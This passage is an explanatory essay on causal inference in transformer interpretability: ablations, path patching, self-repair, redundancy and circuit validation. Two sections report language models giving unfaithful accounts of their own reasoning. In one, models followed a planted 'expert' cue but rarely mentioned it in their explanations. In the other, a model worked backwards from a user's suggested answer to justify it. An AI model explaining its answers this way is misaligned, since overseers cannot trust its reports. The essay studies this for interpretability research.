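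In our network, we can change $L$ by changing either $g$ or $s$. In the other direction, switching from prompt A to prompt B changes $s$ but leaves $g$ at 2. If the behaviour is answering "Yes" rather than "No", only $s$ passes the test. But if the behaviour is answering questions about shops at all, we should compare prompt A with a prompt on another topic. The head might then have nothing to attend to and $g$ might fall to zero, in which case $g$ also passes. So $g$ can be a working part of the mechanism without explaining why the model answered "Yes" rather than "No".

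The mutual manipulability test is less useful for training. A training stage is not part of the finished network, and changing the prompt can't alter what happened during training. Changing the prompt doesn't alter the weights either, although they are part of the network. The test would therefore exclude training from the mechanism that produces an output, but only because it concerns parts of a working system. It can't show that training is irrelevant to why two models behave differently.

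### What an ablation holds fixed

Interpretability researchers rarely name these philosophical criteria, but they make a similar choice whenever they decide what to replace an activation with. Mueller and colleagues list three replacements: zero, an average over many inputs, or the value from another input that has a different answer. Researchers call the first "zero ablation" and the second "mean ablation". In "resample ablation", they take the value from another prompt, often one chosen at random.

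The table gives the value of $L$ on prompt A, originally 3, after each kind of replacement.

| Replacement value | Applied to $g$ | Applied to $s$ |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 |
| Mean of A and B | 3 | 0 |
| Mean of A and C | 1.875 | 3 |
| Value from B | 3 | −3 |
| Value from C | 0.75 | 3 |

Zero ablation makes $g$ and $s$ look equally important. It compares the working head with one that contributes nothing, so it detects anything the behaviour needs, including background conditions. It may also create a state that no real prompt produces.

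Mean ablation keeps a component's average contribution and removes the variation around it, so the result depends on the dataset. Averaging over A and B leaves $g$ at 2 and makes it look like background, whereas averaging over A and C makes $s$ look like background. The average can also be unrealistic. For example, the mean of $s$ over A and B is 0, a value $s$ has on neither prompt.

Resampling avoids this problem for a single component because the network computed the replacement on some prompt. It can also reveal effects that an average would hide. If we draw $s$ at random from A and B, $L$ on prompt A is 3 half the time and −3 the other half. $L$ averages 0, the same as with mean ablation, but the model strongly favours one answer on every draw.

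When researchers take the replacement from one chosen prompt, that prompt determines the contrast. A good pair of prompts differs in the thing the researcher wants to explain and in as little else as possible. Prompts A and B have the same length and grammar, so the swap isolates information about whether the shop is open. If B instead read "The shop, which my uncle runs, is closed", the prompts would also differ in length and in whether they mention an uncle, and a change in the output might have nothing to do with the word "closed".

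### Frozen attention in attribution graphs

A method can also turn something into a background condition without the researcher choosing a contrast. This happened in the attribution graphs that Anthropic researchers published in 2025, including the one for the bleach refusal. To draw each graph, they replaced the network's multi-layer perceptrons with features that approximate them, and held every attention pattern at the values the network had computed on the prompt. Holding these patterns fixed makes one feature's direct influence on another simple to calculate.

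On prompt A, such a graph would treat $g$ as the constant 2, use the equation $L = 2s$, and credit the information from "open" with the full value of 3. On prompt C, the equation would be $L = 0.5s$ and the credit would fall to 0.75. The graphs would show that "open" had less influence on C, but not why the head attended to it less. This is a serious omission for induction heads, because much of what we want to explain is how they find the right earlier word.

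Kamath and colleagues addressed the problem later in 2025, in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. An attention head scores each earlier position by combining information from that position and the current one. Kamath and colleagues split this score into contributions from pairs of features, one at each position. For prompt A, one pair might be a feature for asking permission to enter and a feature for whether a place is open.

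Knowing what produced the score may still not explain the attention. A head raises $e$ to the power of each score, then divides by the total so that its attention adds up to 1. Suppose "open" has a score of 3.33 and every other word has a score of 0, which gives "open" a value of about 28 and each other word a value of 1. Counting only words, prompt A has seven others, so "open" receives 28/35, or 0.8, of the attention. Prompt C has 112 others, so "open" receives 28/140, or 0.2. If $g$ is 2.5 times the attention, it has its original values of 2 in A and 0.5 in C.

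Suppose we ask why the head attended less to "open" on C. The score for "open" is the same on both prompts, so the extra text made the difference, and the features behind the score are background conditions. If we ask instead why the head attended to "open" more than to "shop", we need to cite those features.

### A control for the variable itself

A component may also affect an output without carrying the information a researcher attributes to it. Some components may affect almost every sentence a model writes, so disturbing them would change its answer to a question about a shop along with everything else. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) proposes a standard of evidence for separating these general effects from the effect of a particular variable.

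Eftekharizadeh tested whether models use the real cause of an answer when they later explain it. The models received multiple-choice questions along with a sentence claiming that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This cue made the three main models, which have between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. But when explaining their answers, three of the four models tested attributed them to the cue at most 1.8 per cent of the time. A model might still use the cue internally while writing an explanation that doesn't mention it.

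Researchers might look for this hidden use in three ways, and Eftekharizadeh pairs each with a control:

- If a few components account for most of an effect, compare them with other components from similar layers that matter just as much in general.
- If patching in activations from when the model chose its answer changes the explanation, patch in activations from a run with a different cue. If they have the same effect, it doesn't depend on which cue the model saw.
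- If a direction in the activations predicts the cue, repeat the fitting procedure with the cue labels shuffled, and check whether pushing along the resulting direction has an equal effect.

The evidence for the variable is the difference between the intervention's effect and the control's:

$specificity = \Delta(I_C) - \Delta(I_0)$

Here $I_C$ is the intervention meant to act through the cue, $I_0$ is the matched control, and $\Delta$ is the change in the output. This sense of "specificity" differs from Woodward's. Suppose patching in the activations changes the output by 2, but patching in activations from a run with a different cue changes it by 1.8. Then only 0.2 of the effect could depend on which cue the model saw.

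In the strongest case from the three main models, most of the effect of pushing along a direction had nothing to do with the identity of the cue, because a direction fitted to shuffled labels reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of it. Without this control, the evidence would have looked convincing, since the original direction predicted the cue very accurately and pushing along it had a larger effect than pushing in a random direction with matching geometry.

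No result from the three main models met the standard. A fourth model passed on one measure, but the intervention and its control had changed the activations by unequal amounts. The comparison also changed whether the cue agreed with the model's answer, which could have produced the effect instead. Eftekharizadeh treats a failed test as "not established" rather than as proof that the model doesn't use the cue, because the information could travel by an untested route. The experiments cover one kind of cue in small models, but the controls would be useful in any study that patches or steers activations.

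### A procedure for components and training stages

The same steps can help us decide whether a component or a training stage is a cause or a background condition:

1. **Choose the outcome and the contrast.** We might compare a chat model's probability of refusing with and without "ammonia" in the request, or compare the chat model with its base model on the same request.
2. **Set aside whatever the cases share.** This includes the weights in the first comparison and pretraining in the second.
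3. **Swap each remaining candidate.** For a component, patch in its activation from the other case and let later components respond. For a training stage, repeat the training with that stage changed. A swap that has no effect doesn't rule out a cause, because other components may compensate.
4. **Run a matched control.** For a component, use an activation from a prompt that is similar but lacks the information in question. For a training stage, use the same amount of training on similar examples that lack the feature in question, such as refusals.
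5. **Vary the other conditions.** Repeat the swap on other prompts, or with other random seeds, to find out where the effect stops holding. Report the values tested, and describe the cause in only as much detail as the outcome requires.

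## Why position in the network does not measure causal distance

A component's layer number doesn't measure how many causal steps separate it from the output. Layers run in order, and the last one finishes just before the output appears, but late layers are not necessarily proximate causes of the output, nor early layers distal ones. A researcher with hundreds of candidate components therefore can't reliably use layer position to shorten the list before swapping any of them.

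### Every block adds to the same sum

Take a transformer with 12 layers, each with an attention block and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block, which makes 24 blocks. At each position in the text, the residual stream starts as an embedding $e$, a list of numbers that represents the token there, and each block adds its own list to it. After the last block, the residual stream is

$r_{24} = e + b_1 + b_2 + ... + b_{24}$

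The network rescales this sum and turns it into probabilities. The first block's contribution, $b_1$, is a term in the sum just as $b_{24}$ is, so it has a path to the output that bypasses every other block.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Information stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it. Even the embedding has a direct path to the output, which seems to help the model predict common pairs of tokens, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

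The earlier equations for a transformer, in which each layer's activations depend on those of the layer before, are consistent with this sum but use different variables. In the earlier equations, $a_1$ is the whole state of the residual stream after the first layer, and it affects the output only through later states. In the sum, $b_1$ is only what one block added. The first layer is therefore 12 steps from the output in a graph of states and one step away in a graph of contributions. For the same reason, the final state screens off everything before it, but the last block's contribution does not.

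### Sixteen million paths

A block can also affect the output through any later block that reads what it added. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that this connects components in non-adjacent layers. The small transformer in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) has two attention blocks, two MLPs and a final linear step. A chain of these parts would have five connections, but the transformer has 15. By the same count, our 12-layer network has 325.

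A path from the embedding to the output can pass through or skip each of the 24 blocks, so there are $2^{24}$ paths, or about 16.8 million. Only one passes through every block. The first block has about 8.4 million routes to the output, because each route can pass through or skip each of the 23 later blocks, while the last block has only the direct route. An early block therefore has more long routes than a late one, but their shortest routes are the same length. The true number of paths is much larger, because attention also moves information between positions in the text.

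Counting paths does not measure how much each one matters. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, studied this in image classifiers that also add each block's output to a running sum. In a network with 54 blocks, more than 95 per cent of paths passed through 19 to 35 blocks. They then measured the gradient, the signal that training uses to adjust the weights, along paths of different lengths. Nearly all of it came through paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which made up only 0.45 per cent of all paths. A network trained on a random 23 blocks at a time, and so mostly on short paths, did about as well as one trained in full (5.96 per cent error compared with 6.10 per cent).

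These results show that short paths can dominate training, but a gradient during training is not the same as a component's effect on a particular output. Nor can we fully separate the paths. With two blocks, the final sum is

$r_2 = x + b_1(x) + b_2(x + b_1(x))$

Suppose $x$ is 1, the first block adds 2, and the second block adds the square of its input. The second block then adds $3^2 = 9$, which is more than the $1^2 + 2^2 = 5$ it would add if it squared the 1 and the 2 separately. We therefore can't divide the 9 neatly between $x$ and the first block's output.

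*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* objects more broadly that the sum doesn't let us predict what happens when we change what an early block adds, because later blocks respond in complicated ways. This is a good reason not to assume that interventions have simple effects. The note adds that we could write even an ordinary network as a weighted sum of its layers' outputs, by giving every layer except the last a weight of zero. But those zeros mean that the earlier layers of an ordinary network have no direct path to the output, whereas the earlier layers of a transformer do.

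### How directly late layers act

Late layers seem to act more directly on the output on average, at least in some language models. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped one layer of Llama 3.1 70B at a time while it processed school mathematics problems. Skipping a layer in the first half substantially changed what later layers added, while skipping one in the second half had a much smaller effect on them, even though second-half layers mattered just as much for next-token prediction. The later layers therefore seem to refine the prediction largely independently of one another.

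This is only a tendency, and most of the tests used just ten problems. Csordás and colleagues also measured which pairs of layers affected each other directly, and found that the layers in a pair weren't necessarily close together.

Other measurements can make it look as if a large model hardly uses most of its layers, because the residual stream changes so little from one to the next. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, estimated how many distinct states the residual stream passes through. For the models with at least 7 billion parameters, which have between 32 and 64 layers, the answer was only 1.15 to 2.30. But suppose each of $L$ layers added something completely unrelated to what the others added. The measure would then be

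$\frac{2L}{L + 1}$

which is about 1.94 for 32 layers and never reaches 2. The state after 20 layers still contains everything that the first 19 added, so neighbouring states look alike even if each layer does something new. Fifteen of the 16 models scored below this reference value, largely because their layers added related information. Gahtan and colleagues warn against concluding that the models don't use their depth.

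### Total, direct and indirect effects

To find out how directly a component acts, we have to intervene. Suppose an early component $X$ affects a later component $M$, and both affect the output $Y$:

$M = 2X$

$Y = X + 3M$

On one prompt $X$ is 1, so $M$ is 2 and $Y$ is 7. On another prompt all three are 0. We can now ask how much $Y$ on the first prompt depends on $X$ having its value from that prompt:

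- **The total effect** is the change in $Y$ when we set $X$ to 0 and let everything else respond. $M$ also falls to 0, so $Y$ falls from 7 to 0, and the total effect is 7.
- **The direct effect** is the change when we set $X$ to 0 but hold $M$ at 2. $Y$ falls to 6, so the direct effect is 1.
- **The indirect effect** is the change when we leave $X$ at 1 but give $M$ the value it would have had if $X$ were 0. $Y$ falls to 1, so the indirect effect is 6.

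The indirect effect here is the one Mueller and colleagues define, with $M$ as the mediator. Most of $X$'s influence is indirect, although $X$ also has a direct path to the output.

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total in this example, but they don't always. If the output were $Y = X + 3M + XM$, it would start at 9, and the total effect would be 9, the direct effect 3 and the indirect effect 8. The two parts add up to 11 because removing either $X$ or $M$ also removes the product $XM$, so we count its value of 2 twice. Transformers contain many products like this, including $g × s$ in the shop example.

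### Path patching

Path patching measures the effect of one component on another along chosen paths. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced it to study how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes the sentence about John and Mary with "Mary". *APP* (2025) still lists it among the most widely used techniques for finding circuits.

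To test how a particular head affects the output directly, the team:

1. ran the model on the original sentence and on one with three unrelated names, and saved the activations from both runs;
2. replaced the head's output on the original sentence with its output on the other sentence, and froze every other head at its original value;
3. ran the model with these values, letting the MLPs respond;
4. saved the resulting final state of the residual stream;
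5. ran the original sentence again with this final state in place, and measured the change in the output.

To test a route to another head instead, they used step 4 to save the input that head would have received. In step 5, they gave the head that input and let everything after it respond.

In our small example, path patching would attribute 1 to the direct route and 6 to the route through $M$, matching the direct and indirect effects.

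Wang and colleagues found that only a few heads had a large direct effect, all of them in the last three layers. These included the name-mover heads, which copy "Mary" to the output. Most heads in those layers had little direct effect, so a late position did not guarantee a large one.

The heads that steer attention away from "John" act mainly through the name-movers. Replacing the steering heads' output with their output on sentences where the two names swap roles moved the correct name's logit from 3.55 above the wrong name's to 3.16 below it. An explanation that left out the steering heads because they act indirectly would miss much of why the model predicted "Mary" rather than "John".

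### Why almost every component is a direct cause

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) summarises the interventionist view of causation. On this view, $X$ is a direct cause of $Y$ if some possible intervention on $X$ would change $Y$, or the probabilities of its values, with all other variables held fixed.

If we change $b_1$, the first block's contribution in our 12-layer network, and hold every other block's contribution fixed, the final sum changes. The probabilities then change too, unless the last step removes that particular change. The first block is therefore a direct cause of the output. The same reasoning applies to almost every other component, so we can't use this definition to shorten the list of candidates.

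The definition requires only that some change would affect the output, even if that change never happens on a real prompt. For example, *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) examines small models that sort numbers. In models that sort in two stages, the researchers removed the first attention block's contribution from the residual stream as soon as the next MLP had read it. They concluded that the direct path carried no information relevant to the model's decisions beyond what the MLP had already encoded. A large enough artificial change along that path would presumably still affect the output, so the block would count as a direct cause even though its direct effect on real inputs is negligible.

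The size of a component's direct effect is therefore more informative than whether it has one, but the size depends on which variables the graph includes. Wang and colleagues call an effect direct if it doesn't pass through another attention head, even if it passes through MLPs. If we added the MLPs to the graph as separate variables, some of the same effect would count as indirect.

### When the output becomes the input

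Layer number is an even worse guide to causal distance when a model writes a long answer. The model generates a token, adds it to the text and runs again on the longer text. It also stores some of the values that its attention heads computed at earlier positions, and these help determine where the heads attend at later positions and what they copy. A component active at the tenth token can therefore affect the four-hundredth by changing which words the model writes or by changing the stored values.

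Each generated token is fed back into the network before the first layer, so the last layer's computation on one token can be a cause of the first layer's computation on the next. The last MLP's output can affect later tokens only through the text, because no later attention head reads it. Earlier layers can also affect later tokens through stored values, which attention heads read directly. For example, a change made in layer 5 at one position can reach a later position from layer 6 onwards without passing through the text.

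Csordás and colleagues also tested how much each layer affects later positions by skipping it only in the earlier part of a text and measuring what changed in the later part. Layers in the second half of the network had hardly any effect, apart from some near the top. But the text stayed the same when a layer was skipped, so the experiment could detect only effects through stored values. If the model had been writing its own text, skipping a late layer might have changed one word and then everything that followed.

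We could measure each route by blocking the other. Suppose a researcher strengthens the "harmful request" direction at the tenth token of an answer, and the probability that the model starts to refuse at the four-hundredth token rises from 5 to 65 per cent. If she makes the model write the same words it wrote without the intervention, only the stored values can carry the effect, and the probability might rise to 20 per cent. It might rise to 55 per cent if she instead keeps the new words but recomputes the stored values without the intervention, so that only the text can carry the effect. In this invented case, most of the effect travels through the text.

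### Whether a written reasoning step causes the answer

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but the last step they write is not necessarily the proximate cause of the answer. Suppose a model has to work out how many eggs are left from three boxes of 12 after five break. It writes "There are 36 eggs" and then answers "31". The model may have used the written 36 to get 31. It may also have worked out 31 from the question alone, in which case the written step would be a by-product, even though it comes just before the answer and leads to it logically.

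We can test this by changing "36" to "46" and letting the model continue. If it answers "41", the answer depends on the written number. If it still answers "31", the model may not have used the step or may have corrected the error, so one test might not be enough.

There is some reason to expect written steps to matter in long calculations. Csordás and colleagues looked for signs that models use more layers for harder problems or carry out later steps of a calculation in later layers, but found none. If a model can't do many steps in sequence in a single pass, writing down a result would help, because the next pass could use it from the first layer onwards. This evidence is only indirect, though, and models can also do some reasoning without writing it down. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, worked out that Dallas is in Texas before answering "Austin".

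A written step can also be misleading. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a calculation it could not do reliably, along with an answer suggested by the user. Their attribution graph indicated that the model worked backwards from the suggestion to choose an intermediate result that would lead to it. The written result may still have helped cause the final answer, but the user's suggestion was a cause of both, so an explanation that started with the written step would leave out why the model wrote it.

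Eftekharizadeh found a similar gap when testing models with false expert advice, which strongly affected their answers but hardly ever appeared in their explanations. The models wrote these explanations after their answers, so the explanations could not have caused the answers. If a model had written the same explanation first, we would still need to edit it to test whether the answer depended on it.

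None of this shows how often written reasoning causes a model's answers. A step may be the proximate cause of the answer in one case and a by-product in another. A step that passes the editing test is the proximate cause only in a causal graph that contains only written sentences. If the graph also includes the network's components, the attention head that reads "36" is closer to the answer than the written step is.

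### Ranking paths by their effects

Once we have chosen a graph, we can compare paths by how much of the behaviour they account for. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, did this for induction heads in a transformer with two layers of attention and no MLPs. They kept the original text on the paths they thought were important and fed a different text into all the others. They then calculated

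$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{change with the chosen paths intact}}{\text{change with no paths intact}}$

This study measured the changes in the model's prediction error, and "no paths" meant none of the paths through the induction heads. A score of 100 per cent means that the chosen paths give the same prediction error as the full model on every example.

In the text about Priya Raman, an induction head copies "Raman" when "Priya" appears again. The simplest hypothesis is that the head reads the word directly from the embedding of "Raman". This direct path explained 64.1 per cent of the effect. Also allowing paths from the same word through the first-layer heads raised the figure to 86.2 per cent. The shortest path therefore explained most of the effect but not all of it, even in a network with only two layers.

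A ranking also depends on what we hold fixed. Elhage and colleagues froze the attention patterns in a similar two-layer model and found that paths in which one head copied information from another had little effect on the model's predictions. Because the patterns were frozen, the test, like Anthropic's attribution graphs, left out the effect of first-layer heads on where later heads attend.

Researchers can still use layer numbers to decide where to look first. The last few layers, for example, are a sensible place to start looking for the component that writes a refusal into the final sum. But if a feature in layer 3 raises the probability of a refusal by 40 percentage points and one in the last layer raises it by 1 point, the feature in layer 3 is more important to include in the explanation.

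## Why necessity tests miss causes when components back each other up

The simplest way to test whether a component matters is to remove it and see whether the behaviour stops. Lawyers call this the "but-for" test, because they ask whether the outcome would have happened but for the supposed cause. The test misses a cause when something else would have produced the same outcome without it.

Philosophers often illustrate this with Suzy and Billy, who each throw a rock at a glass bottle. Suppose both rocks arrive at the same moment, and either alone would have shattered the bottle. If Suzy or Billy hadn't thrown, the other's rock would still have shattered it, so neither throw was a cause according to the but-for test. This is overdetermination, in which several causes act at once and each is sufficient for the effect.

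Now suppose Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle used to be. Suzy's throw shattered the bottle, but the bottle would have shattered without it. This is preemption, in which one cause produces the outcome before a backup can.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that both problems can mislead interpretability researchers who remove components one at a time.

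### A head with a backup

Suppose two attention heads, A and B, can help a model choose the right answer. Let $L$ be the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one. A adds 3 to $L$. B adds nothing while A is working, but adds 2.5 if we remove A.

| Heads removed | $L$ | Cost of removal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | – |
| A | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 3 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 3 |

If we remove only A, we might conclude that A hardly matters, although it supplied the whole 3 on this prompt. If we remove only B, we might conclude that B is irrelevant, which is true of what it did on this prompt but would mislead somebody who planned to stop the behaviour by disabling A. Removing both shows that the model needs at least one of them, but we would get the same result if B had supplied the 3 and A were the backup.

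The direct effect is more informative here. If we remove A while holding B at 0, $L$ falls by 3, which is A's full contribution. The total effect is only 0.5 because B makes up the other 2.5, which is the self-repair.

Backups also cause problems for automated searches that remove components one after another and discard any whose removal barely reduces performance. Suppose the cut-off is a drop of 1. A search that tests A first discards it, because removing it causes a drop of only 0.5. Removing B now causes a drop of 2.5, so the search keeps B. The resulting circuit contains only the head that contributed nothing in the intact model. A search that tests B first discards B and keeps A. The study of self-repair in *The Hydra Effect* followed an attempt to automate ablations in a similar way.

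Overdetermination is even harder to detect. Suppose heads A and B each add 3, but a later component caps their total at 3. Removing either head doesn't change the output, but removing both lowers it by 3. Each head's direct effect is also zero, because the other alone is enough to reach the cap. Tests of a single head therefore miss both contributions.

It isn't clear how often this happens. In 2024, Mueller wrote that nobody had yet found simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components push towards the same output, their effects usually add up, so removing one makes a measurable difference. There was already good evidence of preemption, though.

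### Evidence of self-repair

Wang and colleagues found backup heads while studying how GPT-2 small completes the sentence about John and Mary. On average, the model gave the right name a logit 3.56 higher than the wrong one. Three name-mover heads seemed to be mainly responsible. To check whether they had missed other heads doing the same job, the team replaced the output of all three with its average over sentences containing three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5 per cent.

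The team then repeated path patching on the altered model and identified the eight heads that now had the largest direct effect. Before the ablation, four of these heads had already behaved much like name-movers, two had copied both names equally, one had favoured the first "John", and one had seemed to copy the subjects of clauses.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it learns to work without them. But *The Hydra Effect* reports self-repair in a model with 7 billion parameters that was trained without dropout. The study used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. In one example, replacing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute substantially more.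 Late MLPs, which often reduce the probability of the most likely token, also reduced it less. In the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. Self-repair therefore doesn't require dropout, although dropout may still have contributed to the backups in GPT-2.

Both studies used narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual heads while models processed ordinary pretraining text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. They measured

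$\text{self-repair} = \Delta logit - \Delta DE$

where $\Delta logit$ is the change in the correct token's logit, and $\Delta DE$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head with a direct effect of 0.5 is removed and the logit falls by 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

They found self-repair for many later heads, across several model families and sizes. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model's prediction improved after they removed a head that had been helping. We therefore can't correct for self-repair by assuming a model always restores a fixed share of what it loses.

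### Where the repair comes from

Removing a component may reduce performance only slightly because another component takes over. Rushing and Nanda suggest that this could happen if each layer improves a rough prediction already in the residual stream. For example, an early component might write a signal that a name needs copying. The first head able to copy the name does so, and also writes a signal that the name has been copied. If we ablate that head, the first signal remains without the second, so a later head copies the name instead.

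They found some evidence for this idea in GPT-2, where the backup heads started copying names when given the residual stream that the name-movers normally read. However, induction heads don't seem to have backups, so the idea probably applies only to some tasks.

Removing a component can also have little effect because of erasure, in which a later component cancels part of what an earlier one adds. Suppose one component adds 1 to a logit, and a later component subtracts 70% of whatever the first one adds. Removing the first component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this "anti-erasure" and count it as self-repair, but no other component has taken over the first one's role. The small drop correctly measures the first component's net contribution. We can distinguish erasure from backup by checking what the later component contributes in the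 intact network, which is negative for an eraser and zero for a pure backup.

A few neurons can account for much of this effect. Rushing and Nanda studied one head and the 11,008 neurons in the final MLP of Llama-7B. On the tokens where the head had its largest direct effects, the most active repairing neuron often made up for at least 10 per cent of the head's contribution.

Another source of apparent repair is normalisation. Before a transformer calculates its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's size. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so the divisor falls from $S$ to $S'$ and everything left in the stream counts for more. The change in the logit is

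$\Delta logit = (S/S' - 1) × logit + (S/S') × \Delta DE$

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the head supplies 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first part of the equation adds 0.2 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though nothing has replaced the head. This explains why removing heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B often lowered the logit less than expected, although no attention head or MLP came after them.

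Rushing and Nanda put the contribution of normalisation at roughly 30 per cent. They describe this as a share of the head's direct effect in one place and as a share of the self-repair in others, and they warn against treating it as precise. The type of ablation also affects how often the normalisation divisor shrinks. On the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M had its largest direct effect, zero ablation made the divisor smaller every time, while resample ablation did so about 91 per cent of the time. Researchers can prevent this change by holding the divisor at its original value.

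These ablation studies all used models from 2023 or earlier. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied somewhat newer models without removing anything. They compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream, using a score that is 1 if two contributions point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the average score for neighbouring layers was about −0.2, meaning that each layer partly cancelled what the previous one had added. When the team strengthened or weakened one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed to match.

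This suggests that anti-erasure could be common in these models, though it isn't direct evidence of self-repair. Removing a layer would probably also remove some of the correction that normally follows it. The pattern can't explain the backup heads in GPT-2, which was one of the two model families that didn't show it.

It is also unclear why networks have backups, since nobody removes attention heads in normal use. *The Hydra Effect* uses Tinbergen's four questions to suggest that backups may be useful only during training. If updates to the weights occasionally damage a component, a network with backups would lose less performance. This is only a conjecture, but if it is right, an explanation of why a network has backups would have to include training.

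### When a chain of causes doesn't reach the output

Researchers often trace a circuit backwards by finding a component that affects the output, then an earlier component that affects that one. The earlier component may not affect the output, as Mueller shows with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived if there had been no boulder.

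Self-repair has the same structure. Removing head A corresponds to the boulder, B's response to the hiker's ducking, and the model's unchanged answer to the hiker's survival.

Dependence carries through a chain from A to B to C if we can give B any of its possible values by changing A, and every route from A to C passes through B. Mueller thinks individual neurons and heads rarely meet these conditions, because so many components act in parallel. The whole residual stream can serve as a bottleneck, but it contains too much information to be easy to interpret.

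Discarding every component that doesn't affect the output can leave gaps in an explanation. Marks and colleagues (2024) mapped the features that Pythia 70M uses to continue a numbered list with "4". One feature, which promotes the next item in a sequence, appeared in the map with nothing leading to it. Mueller then searched for features that affected that feature rather than the final prediction. The new map included features for particular numbers, which fed into features for lists of numbers, which in turn fed into features for increasing lists.

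The wider search also found features for numbers inside citations, probably because the test examples contained many citations. Including everything that affects an intermediate step would make an explanation unmanageable. Mueller recommends keeping some of these components and testing on more varied text to learn which ones matter in general.

Causal chains that begin in training need the same care. Certain pretraining pages may have produced a feature that a refusal depends on, but the model might still have refused without those pages, because other pages might have produced a similar feature.

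### Noising and denoising

Patching can work in two directions. In noising, a researcher runs the prompt that produces a behaviour and patches in a component's activation from a prompt that doesn't. If the behaviour stops, the component was necessary. In denoising, she runs the second prompt and patches in the component's activation from the first. If the behaviour appears, that activation was sufficient to produce it, given everything else the network computes on the second prompt. Mueller endorses Heimersheim and Nanda's (2024) recommendation to use both.

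Suppose two components, A and B, are on when a request is harmful and off when it is harmless. In an AND arrangement, the model refuses only if both are on. In an OR arrangement, it refuses if either is on.

| Arrangement | Noising A on the harmful request | Denoising A on the harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| AND | The refusal stops | The model still complies |
| OR | The model still refuses | A refusal starts |

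A researcher who uses only noising will find both components in the AND arrangement and neither in the OR arrangement. Using only denoising gives the opposite result. If she uses both methods, any disagreement between them helps to show how the components are connected.

Denoising would also show that head A matters in our earlier example. On a second prompt where both heads contribute 0, patching in A's original activation would raise $L$ to 3. But we would still miss B, because its activation on the first prompt contributed nothing. To find B, we could remove A first, or give B the activation it has when A is missing. Mueller recommends switching on inactive components as well as removing active ones. Switching on a component shows what it can do, which may not be what it did on the original prompt.

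Neither kind of patching detects a necessary component that has the same activation on both prompts, such as the attention strength $g$ in the shop example.

### Several circuits that pass the same tests

Researchers often check a circuit by removing everything outside it and seeing whether it still produces the behaviour. This tests whether the circuit is sufficient, and more than one circuit can pass.

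Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, investigated this in networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, learned XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It contained 85 different circuits that each performed the task perfectly. A single circuit could also have several valid interpretations, each assigning different logical operations to its neurons.

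They then worked in the other direction, starting with two possible algorithms. One checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether the inputs are not both 1. The other checks whether the first input is 1 without the second, or the second without the first. Both give the right output, but their intermediate steps differ.

The team looked for groups of neurons that matched each algorithm's intermediate steps and kept matching under intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Patching had ruled out a false account of the small network that added three numbers, but here it didn't distinguish between two incompatible accounts.

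The 85 circuits must overlap heavily because the network has only six hidden neurons, so they aren't 85 independent backups. Large networks may behave differently, and nobody can list all their circuits to find out. But the experiment shows that an explanation can pass these tests without being the only one that does.

Pluralism about explanation doesn't remove the difficulty, because pluralists expect different answers to different questions, and Méloux and colleagues asked the same question throughout. They say we could accept any explanation that lets us predict or control the network, or adopt stricter criteria. Either XOR algorithm is enough to predict the network's output, but we need further evidence to say which algorithm the network uses.

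### Removing components in sets

An obvious remedy for redundancy is to remove several components together. Wang and colleagues used this to test whether their circuit was complete. They removed the same set of heads, $K$, from both the circuit $C$ and the full model $M$, then compared the results:

$incompleteness = |F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$

Here $F$ is the average logit difference, and $C \setminus K$ means the circuit without the heads in $K$. In our example, a circuit containing only head A looks perfect, because it and the full model both score 3. But if we remove A from both, the circuit scores 0 and the model scores 2.5, so the circuit must be missing something.

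This test was useful for the circuit in GPT-2 small. The full circuit of 26 heads achieved 87 per cent of the model's logit difference, 0.46 short of it. A simpler circuit without the backup heads came within 0.1, so it looked better on this measure. But when the team removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads, such as all the name-movers, the simpler circuit performed much worse than the model.

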